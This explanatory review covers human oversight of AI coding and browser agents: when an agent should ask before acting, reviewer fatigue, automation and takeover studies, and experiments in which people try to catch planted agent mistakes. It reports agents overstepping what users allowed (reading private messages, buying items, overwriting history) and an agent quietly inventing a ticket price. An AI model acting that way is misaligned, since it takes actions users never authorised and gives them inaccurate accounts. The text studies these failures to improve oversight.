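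The developer and the agent can divide the work, with the agent editing the tests while the developer edits the payments file, or they can take turns, as they did after the developer pressed Escape. If both change the code at the same time in separate copies, a version-control program can merge the results, keeping edits to different lines and leaving a person to resolve those that conflict. But the program compares only the text of the code, not what the code does. Suppose the developer limits the shop to three attempts, while the agent, working in another file, sets the library that contacts the card processor to try each request three times. The edits merge without a conflict, but each of the shop's three attempts can now trigger three requests, so the shop may send a charge nine times.

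Shell commands leave fewer options, because they take effect as they run. Two people can't merge "restore yesterday's database" with "add a column to the database" afterwards. Someone has to put them in order, or run one on a separate copy.

### Are the utilities known?

The utilities in the database example were assumed. A real agent would have to learn or guess how bad an unwanted change would be, which varies with the hour, the state of the backups and the person. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers, and label 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Model-played reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but colleagues with different tolerances for risk could plausibly disagree as much.

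*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's lines to any number of options and shows that a fixed threshold on p is guaranteed to be right only under restrictive conditions. Two database changes that are equally likely to be wanted need different thresholds if only one is easy to undo. Doing nothing can also be worth more than 0, because the agent may learn something by waiting or reading further. But a question has no value as information if its answer couldn't change what the agent does next, however uncertain the agent is.

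In a pure utility calculation, a large enough benefit outweighs any drawback, including the lack of permission. Tang and colleagues' most useful correction is to keep a separate record of what the user has authorised, which only verified consent can change, and to remove everything else from the agent's options before the calculation begins. They also remove actions with too high a chance of severe loss. If the colleague who looks after the shop's database has to agree to every change, the agent can't go ahead without that agreement, even with a p of 0.99 for the developer's wishes. Electric Elves had a simpler version of these limits. Users could forbid Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime, or to decide anything by itself in situations they specified, and it had to plan around those bans.

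An agent can sometimes decide whether to act or ask without using utilities and probabilities. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agent should act if one action would be acceptable under every preference the user might have. If each preference can be met but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If no action can meet the request, it should suggest the smallest permitted change to the request's conditions. On the payment job, the agent can send the same identifier with every attempt without asking, because this suits both a developer who wants timeouts retried and one who doesn't. It should ask whether to retry timeouts at all. But the list of possible preferences has to include the right one, and Li and colleagues found that models that correctly chose to ask did not always produce a usable question.

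### Are the probabilities right?

Under Horvitz's rule, an agent acts when it believes that acting is better for the user, so good decisions depend on accurate beliefs. The agent's probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the actions it rates as 95% likely to be wanted really are. Suppose that only 70% are. At 0.95, the agent makes the database change without asking and loses 2 on average, whereas asking a reliable developer would have gained 5.

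LookOut only had to estimate whether an email called for the calendar, and it could check its estimate against what the user did next. A coding agent faces questions that nobody has labelled in advance. It may also confuse uncertainty about its action with uncertainty about the request. For example, it might be 99% sure that its command will add a column correctly but only 60% sure that the developer wants a new column today. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent report its confidence in the action separately from its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score should be high when the user probably has a preference that they didn't state. The probability p in the worked example is about the request, so the agent can't use its confidence in the command as p.

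Language models seem able to follow a threshold once they have estimated their chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts that they might fail to complete, and all of them kept quite consistently to a cut-off in their own estimates. However, an agent can keep to its cut-off even when its estimate is wrong.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the whole calculation. Before each question, their agent imagined the possible answers, estimated how much each would improve its final choice, and asked only if the average improvement exceeded the penalty for asking. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online. Without any tuning, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse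 when the penalty was high. In one set of guessing games at the highest penalty, the agent scored −0.96, when it could have scored 0 by never asking. The two models tested were also less well calibrated on illnesses than on animals, and a wrong diagnosis is the more harmful mistake.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tries to learn the inputs from experience. A separate controller predicts the chance of success, the cost of interaction and the risk of a critical error for each option, then picks the one with the best total. The options include gathering more evidence and calling in a person. The paper shows that if the training data comes from trying each option only once, luck can rank the options in the wrong order.

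None of these methods helps with a question that never occurs to the agent. In the payment job, the agent might be 98% sure that the developer wants failed charges retried, and it would be right. But it needs to estimate the chance that a timed-out charge has already gone through, and it has no reason to do that if it treats every timeout as a failed payment.

### Is the person paying attention?

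Reviewers tire, and each question the agent asks may make the next answer worse. Scerri and colleagues allowed for slow and missing answers, but assumed that any answer Friday received was correct. Turan simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action for a fixed number of reviews, then gets steadily worse until they catch only 20%. With a reviewer who never erred, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost all of the 125 actions for review. With a reviewer who began to tire after 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

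The actions were deliberately hard cases, and the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. But the model does show how fatigue can matter, which a fixed d leaves out. In the model, the share of dangerous actions caught falls by two percentage points with each review after the 25th. If the same decline is applied to the database example, d drops below 0.27 after about 62 requests, and from then on the agent gains nothing by asking, however unsure it is.

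*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to divide a series of image-classification tasks between a person and an AI model. It models people as warming up before they tire and takes account of how much the person has already done, so late in a session it may keep a hard case that it would have passed on earlier. The system was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, but again the people were simulated. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) goes further by including in the plan who holds the initiative and how engaged the person is, so that an agent can weigh how asking now will affect the person's attention later.

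Fatigue and hidden effects are both reasons to doubt a constant d. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of agents' code approve more and comment less over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files, and even a fresh reviewer can't stop a change whose effect is hidden. For the payment job, these models support letting the agent run its tests without a prompt and saving the developer's attention for the database change and the list of failures to retry.

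## Experiments with vehicles and robots

Models of when an agent should ask a person assume that, if that person receives control, they can do something useful with it. Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied whether this was true of people supervising industrial plants, aircraft and cars.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies nobody planned for. The operator also loses the routine practice that would help in those emergencies. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like the novice.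 Takeovers also require more skill than usual, because they usually happen when something has gone wrong.

Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn what those people knew. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would rarely practise on the job.

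Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Watching the system more closely doesn't help much. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something that rarely changes. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. The web shop's retry loop could do the same if the connection to the card processor slowly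 got worse. The retries would keep most payments going through, and the developer might not hear about the problem until the retries stopped working.

Bainbridge based the paper's argument on other people's studies and examples from industry, without running an experiment for the paper. Later researchers tested parts of the argument.

### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in a navigation task that was partly or fully taken over by an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness were slower to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that they most likely lost it because they were passively receiving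 results instead of working them out. On the payment job, a developer would be in this passive position when approving the agent's list of failures to retry instead of writing it.

Sharing decisions with a computer can make performance worse. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, summarise a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber that compared many divisions of labour. People performed better when the computer helped carry out a chosen action, but worse when they and the computer came up with the options together. They also took longer to recover from a failure if the automation had let them line up targets well in advance. Developers who queue several jobs for an agent and turn to something else may have a similar problem. In the experiment, though, people's awareness was better at some of the higher levels of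 automation.

Willems and Heiney tested 16 certified air traffic controllers in realistic simulations with three levels of automation. More automation lowered the controllers' situation awareness and raised their workload, but when expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation. The controllers were new to the planning tool, which may explain some of the extra workload. They trusted the tool least in heavy traffic, when they most needed help.

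In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no trend. Performance tended to improve with more automation while the automation worked (average correlation +0.51), but to worsen after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), as did the workload that people reported (−0.24).

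The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions, with performance figures of +0.68 and −0.90. Only two of the six appear to have tested manual recovery, so the second figure is uncertain, but the pattern fits the finding about passive decisions. It also supports having the agent sort the shop's failed payments and the developer decide which to retry.

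Rank correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce in advance. This is a serious objection to using the averages to choose a setting for a particular job. It is a weaker objection to the general warning that as a system becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less able to take over. That warning also appears in reviews of real systems, and *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls it the automation conundrum.

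### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have timed takeovers most often in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average times from 129 studies. Timing started when the car signalled the driver to take over or when a hazard appeared, and stopped when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

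Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what makes drivers slower to take over. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer on average if they were using a handheld device, and about a second longer the first time they had to take over than the second. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a mounted screen, added only 0.29 seconds. In the few studies that compared types of alert, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds later to a purely visual alert than to one with sound or vibration.

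Having more time available also added 1.35 seconds to the takeover, because drivers use the time to check the mirrors, adjust their position and look at the traffic before they act. A slower takeover can therefore be better. In some of the studies, drivers who had little time or were under heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

A driver's hands can be back on the wheel before the driver understands the situation. Some researchers separately time when the driver's eyes return to the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver intervenes. These times don't show whether the driver has noticed a car in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that they measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. For example, an alert that indicates where the hazard is did not make drivers faster, but it might still help them choose the right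 way to steer.

Carmakers cannot safely design around the 2.72 seconds, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and the reported averages leave out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response cannot hurt anyone. The direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact times. The effect of a first takeover suggests that practice matters, as Bainbridge argued.

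### A robot arm under five arrangements

A driver in these studies either had control or didn't. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared switching control with mixing it, using a robot arm that a person steered with a gamepad. The arm also had an AI model that turned camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers tested five arrangements:

- **Full autonomy:** the model controls the arm alone.
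- **Teleoperation:** the person controls it alone.
- **Takeover:** the model steers until the person moves the stick, and the person then has full control until letting go.
- **Blending:** the model steers alone until the person moves the stick, and the arm then follows the average of the two commands.
- **Agreement weighting:** while the person is steering, the model's share of control depends on how closely the two commands agree in direction.

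The last two use the blending formula for steering, in which *a* is the machine's share. Blending fixes *a* at 0.5 whenever the person steers. Agreement weighting calculates it from the angle θ between the two commands:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

If both commands point the same way, *a* is about 0.998 and the model does nearly all the steering. If the commands are at right angles, *a* is 0.5. If they are opposed, *a* drops to about 0.002, which in effect gives the person control.

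The gripper was an exception in all three shared arrangements. It is either open or closed, so, like a file edit, it has no useful average. If the person opened or closed it, the model could not immediately reverse the change. On the real robot, the person's choice held for five seconds.

Fourteen people without disabilities tried two tasks in simulation, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also watched a real robot arm through a webcam while using it to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They had three tries at each task with each method except full autonomy, and did not know which method was active.

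| Arrangement | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Share of time the person steered the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Agreement weighting | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% |

On the real robot, all three ways of sharing control beat both the person alone and the model alone, and the person steered for less than half the time. In simulation, blending did no better than teleoperation. Zhou and colleagues point to one simulated task in which the person had to keep moving the arm against the model's direction. When the two commands are equal and opposite, blending averages them to zero and the arm doesn't move. Takeover and agreement weighting avoid this by following the person's command when the two conflict.

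Reported workload followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in simulation rated teleoperation at 49.0 and blending at 53.1, while the other two shared methods scored just above 30. On the real robot, all three shared methods scored well below teleoperation's 53.8. An equal blend can therefore save a person effort when the model is roughly right, but can also make them work to counteract its input when it is wrong.

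The samples are too small to rank the three shared methods. Each setting had only two tasks, and a different pair could easily change the order. In simulation, one task suited blending badly and accounted for half of its tries. Takeover had the highest success rate on the real robot, but the researchers tested each shared method only against teleoperation and full autonomy. In simulation, only agreement weighting beat teleoperation by a statistically significant margin.

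The benefit also depended on how good the person and the model were. In a separate simulated test, an expert succeeded 98.8% of the time with teleoperation and between 92.6% and 97.4% with the shared methods, but sharing cut the average time for a successful try from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13. In another set of tasks, the model alone completed 91% of the steps, and agreement weighting raised this only to 95%.

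A man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms also tried the system at home. Sharing control made him faster with the real arm and no less successful, but he found it more work than teleoperation and ranked teleoperation first. He had no training with the shared methods. His preference is limited evidence, but it suggests that some people may want to keep full control even when sharing it would save time.

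### What carries over to software agents

The times measured in cars don't apply to most coding work. Bainbridge noted that a takeover is much easier if the operator can shut the process down cheaply or leave it alone for several minutes. Unlike a driver on a motorway, a developer can usually pause a coding agent working in a project folder for as long as necessary and undo its edits. The exceptions are commands that affect the outside world, such as a change to the shop's live database.

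A driver who looks up can see the road and the nearby cars, and a person steering a robot arm can see the cup. A developer returning to the payment job has to spend time reading to work out what the agent did and why it decided to retry timeouts, and the reason may not be written down. The operators who came in up to half an hour early are probably a better guide to this work than the drivers who took the wheel in under three seconds, although none of these experiments timed programmers.

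Handing the work back to a coding agent is harder too. The robot's model received new camera images two or three times a second, so the person only had to let go of the stick and the model continued from wherever the arm was. A coding agent can reread the changed files, but they may not show what the developer was trying to achieve, which is why the developer in the Claude Code session told the agent to keep the identifier.

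Bainbridge's point about practice could apply to programmers with little change. A developer who leaves all the payment code to an agent gets less practice at thinking through lost confirmations, which is the skill most likely to be needed to fix the agent's mistakes. Writing some of the difficult code by hand would be the equivalent of taking manual control in every shift. These experiments did not measure whether that would maintain a programmer's skills.

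In most of these experiments, people also knew when to step in, because the automation stopped, an alarm sounded or the arm visibly went the wrong way. A defect such as the double charge gives no such signal, so the developer has to notice it before deciding to take over.

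## Experiments on catching an agent's mistakes

Researchers can test whether people notice an agent's mistakes by planting one and recording who catches it. In 2026 several teams did this with people supervising AI agents. Some planted an action the agent should not have proposed, and others planted a fault in finished code. In the two experiments closest to everyday coding, people missed most of the planted mistakes.

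### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest experiment is the one Anthropic cited when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode's reviewing model judged the same commands.

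The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the model stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers were a poor substitute for the model, and they also added little as a backup to it. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the model stopped alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands the model let through.

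Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed flat. The drop is experimental evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to check less carefully as requests pile up. However, hasty testers may also account for more of the late results, because people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. In the database example, even their early catch rate was too low to make asking for approval worthwhile.

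Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the reviewing model and paid for the study, so independent researchers need to repeat the comparison. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. However, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's results don't show how many harmless commands the testers refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 10,000 actions from employees' real work, in which the model blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

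A dangerous command is also an unusually easy mistake to see because the prompt displays it, unlike the double charge on the payment job, which never appears in a prompt.

### Faults in code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) studied silent defects of this sort. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been right several times. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only when something went wrong, such as when one found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. One user described long exchanges made up mostly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "fix this", so a long exchange doesn't show that anyone is checking.

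The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with an obvious fault for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could hand over the code only after it passed automated checks. Correct code and code with a silent defect passed. Code with an obvious fault failed, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

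Participants easily found the obvious faults but fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). This rate varied greatly by task.

| Task | Silent defect | Times fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Lists a member under only one class, even if they attended several | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the file instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
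| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

With a range this wide, the 39% average can't predict how often people would miss defects in other code. The tasks were also short, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because the work seemed unimportant.

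People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they fixed the defect.

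Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so this doesn't prove that slowing down helps people find faults. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured attention by keyboard activity could easily give lower scores to people who were paying more attention. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

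Programming experience helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents often doesn't seem to teach people how to check the agents' work.

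After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in that round to 51% in the second. They went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second round more of their tests exposed the fault and they interpreted the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

An obvious fault may also make people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious fault, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the difference is at most suggestive.

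### Not looking, looking at the wrong thing and misreading the evidence

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did on each task with a silent defect, which shows where the 43 unsuccessful attempts went wrong.

| What went wrong | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Not looking: ran the compulsory checks and nothing else | 6 |
| Looking at the wrong thing: made only general checks | 23 |
| Looking at the wrong thing: tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
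| Misreading the evidence: saw output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Telling people to check the code would have addressed only the first row. People may fail to look more often with permission prompts than with code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether testers failed to read the dangerous command or read it and didn't see the danger.

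Twenty-eight of the 43 failures came from checking the wrong thing. General checks included rerunning the example supplied with the task and asking the agent to "check" its code. On the billing task, a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have passed because the code handled cancellations correctly. Testing whether a charge followed by an equal refund came to zero would have exposed the fault. On the payment job, a developer could test declined cards repeatedly without finding the double charge.

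Having the agent test its own work may add very little. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build features in stages and hidden tests check the result. It reports that 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Knowing that the agent's tests had passed therefore gave a user almost no extra reason to trust the code. Even when agents tried to test every stated requirement, their tests sometimes missed behaviour that the task had specified.

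Misreading is hard to study in a task where few people find the right evidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers the evidence directly. The programmers saw a short function, a description of what it should do, and an AI-written assertion about its result, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that must hold, such as "the list is sorted", so it works like one item in a written definition of done.

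The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Half of the assertions in the experiment were correct, so one that a programmer accepted had about a 59% chance of being correct, compared with 50% before review. Programmers did worst on an incorrect assertion for a function that listed the items two lists had in common. The assertion rejected some right answers when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the problem, while 92% accepted the correct version.

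AI-written explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than they were with no explanation, and less accurate than they were with a complete one. When ten other programmers worked through examples aloud, they often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This makes a missing condition easy to spot, but helps less when every condition seems to be there and one is subtly wrong.

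Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experience predicted accuracy. This may be because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to work out for themselves what might go wrong, and experience may help more with that than with judging a condition someone else wrote. But that experiment had so few beginners and experts that the difference could also be chance.

### The effort of checking

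Checking an agent's work takes effort even when the work is correct. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of an experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues, 60 people did three Python tasks with and without AI help. The help came as suggestions in the code, a chat, or a structured form for making requests, all using the same AI model. The help made people faster and more accurate and reduced their immediate workload, but it also gave them output to verify.

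Fan and colleagues measured this verification load by combining failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. The load varied with the form of help and the difficulty of the task, and it partly accounted for a rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next. The review doesn't report how large these effects were. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because fatigue could raise the measured load by causing more pauses and mistakes.

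*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports an experiment on reading code in which AI help increased immediate workload for code of every size and for readers at every level of experience. The paper attributes this to readers having to compare the AI's output with their own understanding while still having to understand the code. In *When Help Hurts*, by contrast, the AI reduced immediate workload. The results may differ because an AI that writes code saves the person some work, whereas one that explains code still leaves the person to read it.

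Neither experiment measured how well people caught planted mistakes as they tired. Employers could measure this in ordinary work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes occasionally planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's researchers did something similar once per session. A team that did this repeatedly over months, with safeguards to keep the planted errors out of the finished product, could estimate its own d, the share of unwanted changes that its reviewers stop.

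### Fewer prompts, and wishes nobody has stated

These results support asking people fewer, better-chosen questions. If most prompts concern harmless commands, they use up people's attention and lead them to expect that the next command will be harmless too. A reviewing model can stop obvious dangers without tiring, leaving the person to make decisions that require knowledge of the project. In Anthropic's usage records, people also reject whole plans far more often than single actions.

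An independent experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Each participant worked under one of three arrangements.

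| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven out-of-scope actions to the person, but people approved 46% of them. Having fewer prompts to answer did not make people noticeably more careful. The small gap between the first two arrangements could easily be due to chance.

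People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which mostly postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were prompted about. Seventeen of the 35 approved at least one action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements.

The people in Yan's experiment refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. They saw at most 18 actions, each described in plain language, and more than a third were out of scope. They may also have wanted some of the out-of-scope actions. Among people asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which is hardly a failure of oversight if they wanted the call made.

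A reviewing model is weakest at judging what the user would allow, because it cannot know a wish that nobody has stated. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped while trying to help. In most of the misses the company examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the change's history. The user could say immediately whether they had. Anthropic accepts that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, handing the job to the model is "arguably a regression".

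A model can infer some of a user's wishes from past behaviour. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that learned from a user's earlier decisions about sharing data, and from those of similar users. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those where it was highly confident, which still left about one error in 18. The system also needs earlier decisions of the same kind, which a developer who has never had to think about lost confirmations won't have made.

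Routine prompts don't bring out unstated wishes either. On the payment job, one question about lost confirmations would be much more useful than ten more requests to run commands. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that agents should point out which requirements the passing checks didn't test, although they did not try this in their experiment.

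## Experiments on what the interface should show

People who miss a silent defect have often checked something, but not what would have revealed the defect. An interface might help by directing them to it. When a coding agent finishes a job, it can show its user the definition of done that it inferred, the files it touched, the commands it ran and what it is unsure of. Most agents already record much of this in a trace. The hard part is choosing what to show a person who has a few minutes and was doing something else while the agent worked.

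### Small mistakes in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Microsoft's browser agent, Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about AI agents.

In the first study, each person gave the agent three jobs at the same time: add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The trace contained the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza job wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe job in 5 of 10, and the aquarium job in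 10 of 12.

The mistakes that spoiled the aquarium answers were small. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

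Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Another problem was that one participant saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the purpose, and still decided to trust the answer.

### A flowchart, citations and a specification

The second study tested shorter summaries. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a job the agent had finished. They judged whether its answer was correct or said they didn't have enough information to tell. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand in three designs, and the full trace stayed available beside each summary.

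| Design | What it showed | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

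The specification did best and the flowchart worst, but each design was tested on a different set of three jobs, so the specification may have had easier ones. People also spent longer on the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so the extra reading may explain some of its advantage.

On average, people liked the specification most and the full trace least, though each design was at least one person's favourite and another's least favourite. Eight people also ranked the designs by how well they would help with checking, and they put the full trace slightly ahead of the specification.

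### Why a reasonable process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One concluded that the answer was right because the steps "seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because a step looks the same in outline whether the agent carried it out well or badly. For example, "Find the child's ticket price" is a sensible step even if the agent made the price up.

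A flowchart of the payment job would show the agent reading the payments code, listing the temporary failures, writing the retry loop, adding tests and running them. A careful developer might have planned the work in the same order. The agent made its mistake in the second step, when it included timeouts in the list, but the box for that step doesn't show the list. Opening the box would help only a developer who doubts that a timeout means the payment failed.

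Knowing the process can still help someone who has a particular condition in mind. One participant recognized that an answer was wrong because the flow never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the question required. Several others struggled with the specification because they couldn't connect it to what the agent had done. One said the context felt torn apart. So the researchers kept the specification in their last design but attached it to the trace.

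### Faster and surer, but no better at finding errors

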